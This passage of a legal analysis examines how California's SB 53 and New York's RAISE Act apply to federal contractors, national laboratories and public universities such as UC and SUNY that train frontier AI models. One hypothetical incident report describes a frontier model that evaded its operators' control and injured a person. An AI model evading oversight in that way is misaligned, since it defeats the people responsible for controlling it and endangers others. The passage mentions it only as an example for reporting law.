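A laboratory operator might complain that federal reimbursements, if they count as revenue, push it over the $500 million threshold. The threshold might be badly suited to laboratories, but it would not single them out, because a commercial company's income from its customers also counts as revenue.

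Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that SB 53 also lacks exemptions like New York's for academic research and Empire AI. SB 53's exception for conflicting federal contracts treats contractors better than other companies, which a state is free to do.

California could lose this advantage with a small amendment. Suppose it lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations for models trained on federally owned computers, because it thought national laboratories were more likely to work with dangerous biological data. A laboratory contractor would then have duties that a private company training an identical model did not. California could argue that the data justified the difference, but the lower threshold would depend on who owned the computer, and *Dawson* suggests that a court would judge the amendment by that criterion. A lower threshold for any model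 trained on specified kinds of biological data would be much safer legally.

### The exemptions in the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act exempts colleges and universities only for their academic research. The text the New York State Legislature passed also exempts the state-backed Empire AI consortium and its associated institute, without limiting their exemption to research.

| Who trains the frontier model | RAISE Act | SB 53 |
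|---|---|---|
| A federal agency | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| A New York or California state agency | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Empire AI | Exempt | No equivalent exemption |
| A private university doing academic research | Exempt if it is an accredited New York institution | Covered |
| A company working for the state | Covered | Covered |
| A company working for the federal government | Covered | Covered, except where the law strictly conflicts with its federal contract |

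Suppose a private company runs a federally owned laboratory in New York and has revenues above $500 million. Its scientists and Empire AI each train a similar general-purpose model to help design new materials. The contractor has all the duties of a large frontier developer, and Empire AI has none.

The contractor would say that this is the kind of favouritism the Court condemned in *Davis*. New York has excused a research body it supports and regulated one the federal government supports. OpenAI and other private companies have the same duties as the contractor, but that makes no difference, because private tenants in the Texas case were no better off than the federal ones.

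#### How New York could reply

New York could first argue that the tax cases do not apply to safety rules, but that is unlikely to work. The Hanford law was not a tax, and Judge Snyder blocked California's mask ban because it covered federal officers but not state officers.

A better reply is that the RAISE Act treats the two governments alike. It does not cover state or federal agencies, but it does cover private companies that work for either government. If Empire AI is effectively part of the state, its federal counterpart is an agency such as the Department of Energy, which the Act does not cover either. If Empire AI is a separate organisation that the state supports, its counterpart looks more like the laboratory contractor. New York could not then defend the law by showing that it regulates most of the state's own contractors, because West Virginia made the same argument about most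 of its retirees and lost.

The state could also argue that Empire AI and the contractor do different work. Academic researchers usually publish their results, while a laboratory may train models for weapons programs that it cannot discuss. But the consortium's exemption does not depend on publication or any other feature of its research, and in *Dawson* the Court refused to uphold a statute based on a distinction the statute did not make. New York would have to show that the exemption includes this distinction because the law defining Empire AI limits the consortium to a particular kind of research. Even then, a contractor doing open scientific research might be similar enough to Empire AI to win, while one training a model for classified weapons work probably would not be.

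The revenue threshold helps New York less. The heavier duties apply only to organisations with more than $500 million in revenue, so an academic body below that threshold would escape them even without an exemption. The exemption matters most to institutions above the threshold, and some of New York's private universities have revenues of several billion dollars a year. The state could argue that academic bodies are rarely in the same position as large AI companies, but that argument is weaker for these universities.

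Finally, New York could argue that federal work gets its own concession, because the RAISE Act excludes lawful federal activity from what counts as catastrophic risk. A 1983 Supreme Court decision gives some support for considering the whole burden. The Court upheld a Washington State sales tax that applied differently to federal construction projects, because the federal side paid no more overall. But the act's two concessions are far from equal. Empire AI is exempt from the entire act, while the contractor would still have to file the disclosure statement and might not be able to use the federal exclusion at all.

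#### What a court would have to decide

The university exemption gives the contractor a weaker case than the Empire AI exemption does. It covers private universities that have no special connection with the state, and it protects their academic research even when a federal agency pays for it, so many of those who benefit deal with the federal government. A court would probably see the exemption as a preference for academic research, and the contractor is excluded because it is a company, whoever its customer is.

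The claim based on Empire AI is much closer. A court would have to decide whether the consortium is part of the state or a separate body, what features define it, and whether a laboratory contractor shares them. The answers would depend on how both organisations work, including who controls the research and whether outside scientists can use the computers. The contractor would have a serious argument if it did open research much like Empire AI's, but New York would have a good chance of winning if the consortium operated largely as a state agency.

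Even a contractor that won might not escape regulation for long. In *Davis*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state can cure discrimination by extending the benefit or by taking it away from the favoured group. New York could exempt comparable federal contractors, or repeal Empire AI's exemption and require both to comply. The act also has a severability clause, under which the rest of the act stays in force if a court strikes down one part.

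## Which other federal defences would a contractor or AI company have?

A contractor with no immunity and no discrimination claim can still escape a state duty that federal law displaces. This kind of defence is narrower than immunity. The contractor usually has to show that a particular state duty conflicts with a particular federal law, decision or instruction, and it must still perform all its other duties.

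Contractors' defences are strongest when federal law forbids them to disclose something, or when a federal official ordered the act that the state wants to punish. Licensing and purchasing cases will help them less, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets a state decide who is fit to work for the government or what the government pays.

### Licensing and New York's disclosure statement

In 1954 a construction company, Leslie Miller, won a contract to build facilities at an Air Force base in Arkansas. Arkansas then prosecuted the company for bidding and building without a state contractor's licence, and a court fined it.

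In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a federal contractor's conviction for working without a state licence. Congress had told the armed services to award such contracts to the "responsible" bidder with the most advantageous offer. Federal regulations listed what made a bidder responsible, including its experience, finances and past performance, and Arkansas's licensing board considered much the same factors. The licence requirement would therefore have given the board "a virtual power of review" over federal officials' earlier decision that the contractor was responsible.

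To use this defence, a contractor must show that federal law leaves federal officials to decide whether the contractor is fit for the work, and that the state is using a licence requirement to decide the same thing. Rubenstein reads the case narrowly and thinks states can ordinarily still license the doctors and armed guards who work for federal contractors. On that view, a state may check that a doctor is qualified to practise medicine, but not that the doctor's employer is qualified to hold a federal contract.

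New York's disclosure statement rule, in section 1428 of the RAISE Act, is best described as a compulsory filing, with a fee, that the state has made a condition of doing the work. Although it resembles a licence, the text published by the New York State Legislature contains no test of competence and gives the regulator no express power to refuse a statement.

Most of the information is about ownership. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer lists only owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner. A company that transferred ownership of a finished model to the Department of Energy would have to renew early.

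The penalty clause also makes section 1428 look more like a filing rule than a licence. After notice and a hearing, the regulator may charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false information remains uncorrected, plus an amount equal to any unpaid share of costs. The clause does not let the regulator stop a training run or take a model offline. A year without a statement would cost $365,000, very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The Attorney General might seek more, because the act separately allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to "transmit" a required document, and a disclosure statement is arguably such a document.

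The clause is also poorly drafted. It refers to a "large frontier model", a term the act does not define. It also penalises only those who develop, deploy or operate such a model "in part" in New York, while the prohibition covers work done there "in whole or in part". A contractor that worked only in New York could argue that it had broken the rule but could not be penalised under this clause. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would spare the developers with the closest ties to the state.

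*Leslie Miller* probably does not defeat section 1428, because New York is not judging whether a contractor is fit for federal work. That could change, since the regulator decides what else the statement must contain. If the regulator demanded proof of technical competence and treated statements as incomplete until it was satisfied, it would be judging contractors' fitness, as Arkansas's board did.

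The fee is also easier to defend than Florida's fertilizer fee in *Mayo*, because New York charges the company rather than the government. A contractor that runs a whole federal laboratory would have a better argument if it compared the filing with the Kentucky permits in *Hancock*. An AI company that already sells frontier models in New York would have to file whether or not it did federal work.

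### Federal purchasing rules

A state cannot take over decisions about prices and terms that federal law assigns to federal purchasing officials. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle in *Public Utilities Commission of California v. United States* (1958), the freight-rate case that the judges in *CoreCivic* read differently. California required state approval for reduced rates that federal officials were meant to negotiate. The requirement would also have forced the Army to sort mixed shipments into the state's categories of goods, which could have delayed a truckload by up to thirteen hours.

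In *Paul v. United States* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to milk. California set minimum wholesale prices and enforced them on sales to three military bases. At Travis Air Force Base, this cost the federal government about $15,000 a month. The Court held that the state could not apply its prices to milk for mess halls and commissaries that the bases bought with money from Congress. Federal law required officials to seek competitive prices, and California's price rules effectively eliminated competition.

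Twenty years earlier, the Court had let Pennsylvania apply its minimum milk prices to sales at a military base. The federal purchasing regulations then in force did not override state price laws. But Congress rewrote the purchasing statutes in 1947, and the new regulations required competition without an exception for state-set prices.

These cases protect a contractor when a federal statute, or a regulation with the force of law, governs how officials buy and the state rule takes that decision away. Higher costs are not enough. In the freight case, Justice William O. Douglas distinguished the state's rule from taxes that merely made federal work more expensive. Even on those facts, three justices dissented, including Justice John Marshall Harlan, who found it hard to believe that Congress had decided to override state rate regulation "in such an obscure manner".

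SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not set the price of a model or require state approval of a sale, so neither law conflicts with federal purchasing rules in this way. An AI company could complain about following different rules in different states. An Army general made a similar complaint in the freight case, testifying that arranging shipments under 48 sets of state rules would create an "administrative morass". The Court treated that burden as evidence of how serious the conflict was, but it still required a conflict with federal purchasing policy.

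A valid federal purchasing regulation could give a contractor a defence. If it required contractors to report AI incidents to the Department of Energy and nobody else, a contractor could not also report them to New York, and the federal rule would prevail.

### Conduct the government ordered

The next defence protects a contractor if the government validly authorised its work and the contractor stayed within that authority. It comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co* (1940), in which a company had built dikes in the Missouri River under a federal contract. The dikes redirected the river, which washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company was not liable.

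The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) created a related defence for suppliers of military equipment. A Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward, although the federal contract required it to open outward. By five votes to four, the Court held that state law on defective designs must give way if:

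- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that the manufacturer could not obey both Virginia's supposed duty of care and its contract. It contrasted this with a contract for an air conditioner that specifies only how much cooling the government wants. If state law requires a safety feature that the contract does not mention, the manufacturer can add it and still fulfil the contract.

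Two decisions in 2026 made these defences less useful to contractors. In *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Alejandro Menocal, et al* (2026), GEO ran an immigration detention center in Aurora, Colorado. Detainees had to clean common areas without pay and could do other jobs for $1 a day. When they sued, GEO argued that *Yearsley* barred the case because its federal contract authorised these policies. The trial judge disagreed, finding that GEO had developed the policies itself, and GEO tried to appeal before trial.

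The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against GEO on 25 February, and all nine justices agreed on the result. *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued, so GEO had to wait until the end of the case to appeal. Justice Elena Kagan explained that the government's immunity does not pass to those who act for it. If a safety employee sued a laboratory contractor for retaliation under SB 53, the contractor might therefore have to go through a full trial before an appeals court considered whether federal officials had ordered the dismissal.

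The other decision, *Hencely v. Fluor*, concerned a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016. A Taliban operative who worked under Fluor, a military contractor, killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier, confronted the bomber and suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army had approved the bomber's employment despite knowing of his past links to the Taliban. But its investigation mainly blamed Fluor for failing to supervise him and for letting him check out tools that he did not need for his job. He used those tools to build the bomb.

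On 22 April 2026, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to reverse a lower court's ruling that federal law barred Hencely's negligence claims because they arose from combat operations. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the act that led to the lawsuit. Fluor had allegedly disobeyed its instructions, so the state-law claims did not conflict with any federal decision, and the government's war powers did not change this.

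Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought the Constitution kept states out of combat operations altogether. He warned that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, which could expose sensitive documents and put commanders' decisions before a jury. An AI contractor accused of skipping a safety test at a weapons laboratory might defend itself the same way, but only three justices thought this risk was enough to stop a lawsuit.

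Thomas also wrote that, unless a statute provides otherwise, states may regulate federal contractors "on the same terms as any private company", even if this indirectly burdens federal work. This weakens the argument that a laboratory contractor shares some of the government's immunity, and a state can now cite a recent majority opinion in reply to Justice Marshall's remarks about contractor-run plants. The argument is still available, though, because the majority did not discuss *Goodyear* and the case did not involve a federal facility inside a state.

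#### How this would work for an AI safety duty

*Yearsley*, *Boyle* and *Hencely* involved claims for compensation, so a court would first have to decide whether their reasoning also applies to a state penalty. It probably does when the contractor cannot obey both the state and the federal government. The contractor whose framework promises outside tests of every new model is again an example.

- The Department orders the laboratory to use the model at once, without testing. The contractor has a good defence if the official had authority to give that order.
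- The Department asks for a working model by June but says nothing about testing. The contractor probably has no defence, because it could have planned for both, like the manufacturer of the air conditioner.
- The Department requires testing and the contractor skips it to save money. The contractor has no defence, and its position is much like Fluor's.

*Boyle* itself may offer only limited protection to a contractor in California. *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation*, an article from the law firm Wiley, notes that the Ninth Circuit has generally limited the case to military equipment, and that whether it covers service contracts is disputed. A targeting model built to the Pentagon's specifications might count as equipment, but running a research laboratory looks much more like a service.

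Congress can give contractors broader protection. Thomas pointed out that it has done so for lawsuits against contractors in the atomic weapons testing program. No comparable statute appears to protect contractors that train AI models.

### Secrecy and redaction

Federal secrecy law gives a contractor its clearest defence, because disclosing protected information can be a crime. Executive Order 13526 governs most classified information. A person may see that information only if the government has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need it for authorised work. Federal agencies can clear state officials, but a state cannot require them to do so.

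The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 separately protects "Restricted Data", which includes data about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government removes the protection, whereas other information becomes classified when an official decides it should be. The act makes it a crime for a government contractor or its employees to knowingly give Restricted Data to someone not authorised to receive it.

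This could affect AI companies that do no government work. Both state laws treat expert-level help with a nuclear weapon as a possible catastrophic risk, so a careful developer will test for it. If a model produces a workable design detail during the test, the company's records may contain Restricted Data.

Courts have not settled how far the government can silence a private company in this position. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although its author said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court decided the question.

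To displace a state duty, a contractor must point to a conflicting federal restriction that comes from the Constitution or a valid statute, a rule Justice Thomas repeated in *Hencely*. An official's preference for secrecy is not enough. The Atomic Energy Act meets that test, and the classification system very likely does too, because it rests on the President's constitutional powers and on criminal statutes. A confidentiality term in a contract has less force by itself, although California's exception for conflicting federal contracts may give it effect in that state.

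#### Published documents

The redaction clauses in the two laws prevent most conflicts over frameworks and transparency reports. A company could publish its general approach to nuclear testing and withhold the questions, scores and thresholds.

The duty to keep the unredacted information for five years is harder to comply with. Classified documents must stay in approved storage, and a company that leaves a laboratory at the end of a project may not be allowed to take them. The sensible solution is for the laboratory to keep them on the company's behalf. If a state required the company to hold its own copies, the federal storage rules would prevail.

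Redaction also does not permit a false statement. If a classified test found that a model could help someone design a warhead, the company could withhold the result, but it could not announce that the model posed no nuclear risk. Both laws excuse a developer's statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception would more readily protect an employee who had no access to the classified result than one who had read it.

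#### Reports to the state

The redaction clauses do not cover these private reports, but a contractor could often file one without breaking secrecy law. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, an incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. New York requires the same details. For example, a contractor could report, without classified details, that on 3 March a frontier model in internal use evaded its operators' control and one person was injured.

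If the date or the existence of the project is classified, the contractor cannot report it, and federal law overrides the state duty to that extent. The contractor must still report its other incidents. The 24-hour report of an imminent danger does not have to go to a state body, so the contractor could send it to the FBI if the FBI had jurisdiction.

Summaries of internal risk are more difficult because they are meant to convey what the developer's assessments found. If a weapons laboratory removed the classified findings from its summary, the state might learn almost nothing from it.

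California can also send incident reports to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but it must first "strongly consider" risks to national security. New York's regulator can send them to other government bodies and "may" consider those risks, but doesn't have to. A contractor therefore has more reason to worry under New York's law that sensitive but unclassified information will be shared.

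SB 53's whistleblower rules raise a similar problem. A developer may not use a policy or contract to stop safety staff from disclosing serious dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Federal secrecy law overrides this rule when the disclosure would give classified information to a state official without clearance. But it does not require a contractor to block reports to cleared federal officials, such as those in the Department of Energy's inspector general's office, so SB 53 would still protect an employee who reports to them.

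### Example – a company trains its model on a federal computer

An AI company with annual revenues above $500 million trains a frontier model on a Department of Energy computer in California. The company is working under a cooperative research and development agreement, in which a federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment or computing time but does not pay the partner. The company's engineers run the training, and the company owns the model. Laboratory scientists use the model for six months of chemistry research. The company then releases it to the public, including customers in New York.

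| Duty | Before public release | After public release |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework (SB 53) | Applies from the start of training | Applies |
| Transparency report (SB 53) | Due when the scientists receive the model | New report due if the company has substantially modified the model |
| Incident reports (SB 53) | Apply, without classified details | Apply, without classified details |
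| Summaries of internal-use risk (SB 53) | Apply, without classified details | Apply, without classified details |
| Whistleblower protection (SB 53) | Applies | Applies |
| Framework, reports and disclosure statement (RAISE Act) | Do not apply to this model | Apply |

Before the model is released, almost every California duty still applies to the company, even though it trained the model on a federal computer. The company cannot rely on *Leslie Miller* or *Paul* because the government is not buying anything from it, and federal law distinguishes these research agreements from purchasing contracts. It cannot rely on *Yearsley* either, because the laboratory allowed it to use the computer but did not order it to train a model without a framework.

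The transparency report is due before the public release because the laboratory's scientists are using the model for their own research, not mainly testing it for the company.

Suppose the scientists need answers about toxic chemicals that the model normally refuses to give. The company has promised in its framework to keep this safeguard on every model it deploys, but the Department validly directs it to remove the safeguard from the laboratory's copy. The company then has a good argument that California cannot fine it for obeying. It loses that argument if it later sells the version without the safeguard to the public, because the government did not direct that sale. It would be breaking its own framework and could face a fine in either state.

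The agreement may also require the company to keep some results confidential. Federal law generally lets a laboratory protect results from such an agreement for up to five years, but that does not by itself forbid the company to report on its own model, so the company would need a term in the agreement that did. Even then, California's contract exception might not apply if the laboratory's operator, rather than the Department, signed the agreement.

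Classified test results stay secret after the model is released. If the laboratory found that the model could help with nuclear weapon design, the company could not publish the details or send them to either state, even though anyone could now use the model. The company would still have to manage the risk under its framework, and neither the research agreement nor secrecy law would require it to release the model.

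## What happens when the developer or operator is a public university?

A public university belongs to a state, which gives it some protections that a private contractor lacks. These protections are separate from the federal government's immunity and depend on who is trying to regulate the university. California has broad power over most of its public bodies, but its constitution puts the University of California (UC) largely beyond the legislature's control. If New York tries to enforce its AI law against UC, the main question is whether New York can take UC to court. When UC runs a federal laboratory, it can also use the same defences as any other contractor.

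### A state's control over its own institutions

A state does not regulate the federal government when it tells its public university how to train a model on the university's own computers. The state can usually also stop the university from using those computers for federal work.

The closest precedent concerns county jails. McHenry and Kankakee counties in Illinois earned millions of dollars by holding immigration detainees for the federal government. In 2021 Illinois passed a law requiring its counties to end such agreements, and the two counties sued. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, upheld the law in *McHenry County v. Kwame Raoul* (Hamilton 2022). The law bound only state and local bodies. Federal officials could still hold detainees in federal buildings or hire private companies, and either side could already end the agreements on thirty days' notice.

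The counties pointed out that Congress had authorised agreements with a state's "political subdivision" as well as with the state itself. The court replied that an agreement requires consent, and that Congress would have to speak plainly to take away a state's control over its own counties. The Fifth Circuit had already upheld Texas's opposite policy of requiring its cities to cooperate with immigration enforcement.

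On this reasoning, California could forbid California State University, which the legislature controls by ordinary statute, from training frontier models for the Department of Energy on the university's own computers. The Department could turn to a national laboratory or a private university instead. California could not safely extend the ban to Stanford, which is private. Hamilton's example of a plainly invalid state law was one barring private businesses from selling food to federal detention centers.

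The opinion also left open an objection under state law, since some local bodies have state constitutional powers that the legislature cannot remove. UC has such powers, although McHenry and Kankakee did not.

### How independent is the University of California?

Under Article IX, section 9 of the California Constitution, UC is a public trust run by a corporation called the Regents of the University of California, which has "full powers of organization and government". The text lets the legislature intervene only for a few purposes, such as protecting the university's funds and requiring competitive bids for construction and purchasing.

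Elected officials still have influence over UC. The Governor and three other elected state officials sit on its board, and the Governor appoints 18 more members, with the Senate's approval, for 12-year terms. But a governor who wanted UC to adopt an AI safety policy would have to persuade the board.

Courts have allowed somewhat more regulation than the text suggests. In *San Francisco Labor Council v. Regents of University of California*, Justice Clark (1980) described three further powers for a unanimous California Supreme Court:

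- The legislature decides how much state money UC receives, and the Regents cannot force it to fund salaries.
- The legislature can apply general laws to UC if they also govern private people and companies. Workers' compensation is an example.
- The legislature can apply rules for public bodies to UC on matters of statewide concern, but not if the rules involve the university's internal affairs.

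The statute in that case required the Regents to pay certain manual workers at least the usual local wage. The court held that none of these powers supported the statute. It provided no money, and private employers had no such duty, since many pay below the local average. The legislature had declared the subject a matter of statewide concern, but the court was not bound by that declaration and treated pay as central to the university's independence.

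State labour officials made a similar argument in *Regents of University of California v. Aubry* (1996), contending that wages on two UC building projects were a matter of statewide concern. UC won that case too, in the California Court of Appeal.

SB 53 looks more like workers' compensation than like the wage statute, because it imposes the same duties on private AI companies. If the legislature amended SB 53 to name UC, the amendment would probably be valid. UC could object that a safety framework would affect which experiments its professors can run, but Clark did not exempt the university's internal affairs from the power to apply general laws.

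A law written only for UC would be much more vulnerable. Suppose the legislature required UC, but not private companies, to get a state official's approval before any large training run. California would have to show that the law addressed a matter of statewide concern and not the university's internal affairs, yet deciding what research to do is at least as central to a university as deciding what to pay its carpenters.

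### Does SB 53 already cover UC?

Even if California has the power to regulate UC's AI research, SB 53 might not do so. The law applies to a "person" and does not define the word. Under the rule in *Wells*, general words usually exclude public bodies if including them would infringe sovereign powers, which favours UC.

A lawyer for the state could reply that UC might be treated like a private university when it trains a model, because it has been treated like a private party before. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that UC was so independent that, unlike other state agencies, it was subject to the interest-rate limits that then applied to private parties.

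The rest of SB 53 makes this reading less likely. The text in AGORA names UC several times in the part about public computing, so legislators knew how to refer to it. California's Labor Code already protected employees who report violations of law, and one of its sections expressly extends that protection to UC employees. SB 53 added its whistleblower rules for AI safety staff to the same code without a similar extension. SB 53 therefore probably does not cover UC, although this is less certain than it is for a federal agency.

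UC's safety staff would still have the older whistleblower protection, which SB 53 expressly preserves. But if UC had no duty to publish a framework, they could not complain that it had not published one.

If a court treated UC as a person, UC would almost certainly be a large frontier developer. Its ten campuses and six medical centers are not separate entities for tax purposes, according to the UC Office of the President's *Tax Status of the Regents of the University of California*. A small research group at UC Merced would therefore be part of an organisation whose revenues include those of UCLA's hospitals, and would have the same duties as a major AI company.

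### New York's exemption for academic research

New York's position is clearer because the RAISE Act covers only nongovernmental bodies. The State University of New York (SUNY) is a corporation, but a state statute created it as a public body, so a SUNY campus is probably not a "person" under the Act.

SUNY does not have UC's constitutional independence, so the legislature could change this. According to the State of New York's *Regents of the University*, the state constitution lets the legislature increase, modify or diminish even the powers of the University of the State of New York, a separate body that supervises education across the state.

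The academic exemption therefore matters mainly to private universities such as Columbia and Cornell. The New York State Legislature's text protects only "academic research regarding artificial intelligence models", so each project has to qualify.

The act does not define academic research. A professor who trains a model to study how models deceive people, and publishes the results, is clearly exempt. A university that trains a model to answer applicants' questions is not doing research. There are harder cases:

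- A chemistry department trains a general-purpose model to help design catalysts. Read strictly, this is research with an AI model and not research "regarding" one. A court would probably read the exemption more generously, since the department would have to study the model to know whether it worked.
- A drug company pays for the work and receives the results first. The exemption does not mention funding, so the answer would probably depend on whether the university's researchers control the project and can publish.
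- A professor from Massachusetts trains a model on a computer in Albany. The exemption does not apply, because the professor's university is not in New York.

A university can also lose the exemption as a project develops. If Cornell trained a model for research and then sold access to it, the sale would not be academic research, and Cornell's revenues would make it a large frontier developer. If Cornell instead transferred the finished model to a new company, the company might have no duties, because it did not train the model.

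The Research Foundation for SUNY, a private nonprofit corporation, administers SUNY's research grants and employs many of the people who work on them. It is neither a government body nor a college. If its employees trained a frontier model, New York's regulator could treat the foundation as the developer. A court would probably extend the exemption to the foundation when it carried out a campus's own academic research, but the text does not explicitly include it.

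No university appears to have trained a model above 10^26 operations by itself. Shared public computers could make that more realistic.

### CalCompute and Empire AI

SB 53 provides for a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster. Four members represent UC, other academic institutions and national laboratories, and the rest come from labour organisations, public interest groups and the technology field. The consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to place CalCompute within UC, and its report to the legislature is due by 1 January 2027.

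In late 2026 CalCompute was still a plan. SB 53's CalCompute provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. The law describes a "fully owned" platform but does not specify who would own or use it. A consortium is supposed to recommend how to govern CalCompute and how to choose which projects may use it, but the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the funding, says the consortium cannot be formed without it.

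In *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, Echelman (2026) reported in November that some colleges were designing their own alternatives to ChatGPT, and that UC and the community colleges were both discussing expansion.

New York is further ahead. Governor Hochul launched Empire AI, a nonprofit consortium, in 2024 with a plan for more than $400 million in public and private money. Its founding members include two public university systems, SUNY and the City University of New York, along with Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the Simons Foundation. Its computing center is at the University at Buffalo, a SUNY campus. Researchers from member institutions began using its first computer in 2024, and the state has since funded an expansion.

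This mixed membership affects the discrimination argument a federal contractor might make against the RAISE Act. Empire AI looks more like a separate organisation the state supports than a state agency, which helps the contractor. New York could respond that most founding members are private, so the exemption does not simply favour the state and its institutions.

The Empire AI exemption covers the consortium and its associated institute, not everyone who uses the computer. If a Columbia professor trained a frontier model on it, Columbia would probably be the developer and would have to rely on the academic exemption. A company that trained a commercial model on the same machine would have no exemption. CalCompute's users would be in a similar position under SB 53.

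### When a public university runs a federal laboratory

A public university that signs a management and operating contract becomes a federal contractor but remains a state body. The University of California ran Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory under this arrangement for more than fifty years, and one dispute from that period reached the U.S. Supreme Court.

A mathematical physicist sued UC in federal court for breach of contract, alleging that it had agreed to employ him at Livermore and then refused because he could not get a security clearance. UC relied on the Eleventh Amendment, which generally prevents private parties from suing a state in federal court without its consent. The physicist replied that the lawsuit could not cost California anything because the Department of Energy had agreed to pay any judgment.

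The Ninth Circuit agreed with him, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. In *Regents of the University of California v. Doe*, Justice Stevens (1997) explained that UC's legal liability mattered, not whether someone else would reimburse it. Similarly, California would still be a state if it bought insurance against falls on its Capitol steps.

The decision concerned immunity from suit, not from regulation. UC remained a state body despite federal reimbursement, but its immunity belonged to California, which can waive it. That immunity would not protect UC from a duty that California validly imposed. To be protected from California, UC, like a private contractor, would have to show that the state was controlling federal work.

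State law had already governed some of UC's relations with laboratory staff. In *Miklosy v. Regents of the University of California* (2008), two computer scientists at Livermore alleged that UC had retaliated against them for reporting problems with a large laser project. The California Supreme Court applied a state whistleblower statute for university employees, even though the two scientists worked at a federal laboratory. It held that they could not sue for damages because UC had ruled on their internal complaints in time. The legislature later made such lawsuits easier.

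If UC is not a "person", SB 53 does not apply to a laboratory that UC runs directly, even for duties that the state could validly impose on a private contractor. SB 53 does cover a company that UC forms with private partners to run a laboratory, because that company is a separate private body.

The private operator might then complain that California regulates it but not the state's own university. That would be the strongest discrimination argument against SB 53. California would answer that the law covers neither the federal nor the state government, and that a private company is not comparable to either. This answer is strongest when UC does its own research, and weaker when UC and the company do the same job for the same Department.

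### Could California control a laboratory through its university?

Suppose the Department of Energy wants a UC-run laboratory to train a model that can design new pathogens, so that the department can prepare defences. California's leaders object, and they might try one of several ways of using their power over UC to stop the project.

Before UC signs or renews a contract to run a federal laboratory, California can decline to provide its services, as Illinois did in *McHenry*, and the Department can look for another operator. But under California's constitution, the Regents decide what contracts UC accepts, and a statute forbidding them to run a federal laboratory might violate that constitution by interfering with the university's internal affairs.

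The Regents could agree to run the laboratory only if the Department accepted an AI safety framework or outside testing. This would not be state regulation, because the Department could refuse. If it accepted, the contract would bind it by its own consent. This is probably the safest way for a state university to influence a federal AI program.

A state law that ordered UC to leave its contract early would make UC break that contract. The Illinois counties had a right to end their agreements at short notice, but the standard federal clauses for this kind of contract let only the government terminate for convenience. Besides claiming immunity, the Department could therefore argue that the state law violates the US Constitution's ban on state laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts".

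California's weakest option would be to order UC to stay at the laboratory but refuse the work. Illinois withdrew its own jails, while the laboratory and its computers belong to the federal government. If California told UC's scientists which models to train on those computers, it would be dictating how a federal facility does federal work, which the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Goodyear* forbids. California could argue that it was only managing its own employees, but being their ultimate employer would not give it authority over a federal program they carry out under a federal contract.

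The contract would also let the Department direct UC in writing to do the work. If UC refused, the Department could reduce its fee, decline to reimburse the cost of following the state's order, or terminate the contract and bring in a new operator. The federal government could also sue UC, because a state's immunity does not protect it from lawsuits by the United States.

The standard contract requires UC, as the operator, to comply with "applicable" federal, state and local laws. That would not settle a dispute about SB 53, because the parties would still disagree about whether SB 53 applied. A clause this general is also unlikely to count as a waiver of federal immunity, which only Congress can give.

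### When another state tries to enforce its law

A state can consent to lawsuits against its own universities but not against another state's. The leading case arose from a tax dispute between California and an inventor, Gilbert Hyatt, who said he had moved to Nevada. Hyatt sued California's tax agency in Nevada, alleging that its auditors had harassed him and invaded his privacy. A jury awarded him nearly $500 million, which the Nevada courts later reduced to $100,000.

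In *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that Nevada's courts could not hear the case without California's consent, overruling a 1979 decision that had allowed such lawsuits. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Constitution's structure implies that each state is immune from private suits in other states' courts. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought that states could choose whether to grant each other this immunity as a courtesy.

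Suppose an AI safety engineer works from Los Angeles for a SUNY campus and loses her job after warning about a model. If SUNY shared New York's immunity, a California court could not hear her claim, even if SB 53 covered SUNY. The Eleventh Amendment would probably block a claim in federal court too. She would have to sue in New York's own courts, if the state allowed it.

Under federal law, only the U.S. Supreme Court can hear disputes between two states. If UC counts as California, New York's attorney general could not sue it for penalties in New York's courts. The Supreme Court might not hear the case either. In 1888 it refused to help Wisconsin collect a penalty from an insurance company in Louisiana, because its power to hear cases brought by states did not extend to enforcing their penal laws.

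#### Is a university part of the state?

These protections belong to the state and to bodies that are legally part of it, known as "arms of the state". The Supreme Court narrowed that category on 4 March 2026, in a ruling on two accidents involving New Jersey Transit buses. One bus hit Jeffrey Colt in Manhattan, and another hit a car carrying Cedric Galette (Howe, *Supreme Court rules that New Jersey Transit can be sued in other states*). Each man sued where he was injured. New York's highest court let Colt's case continue, while Pennsylvania's dismissed Galette's.

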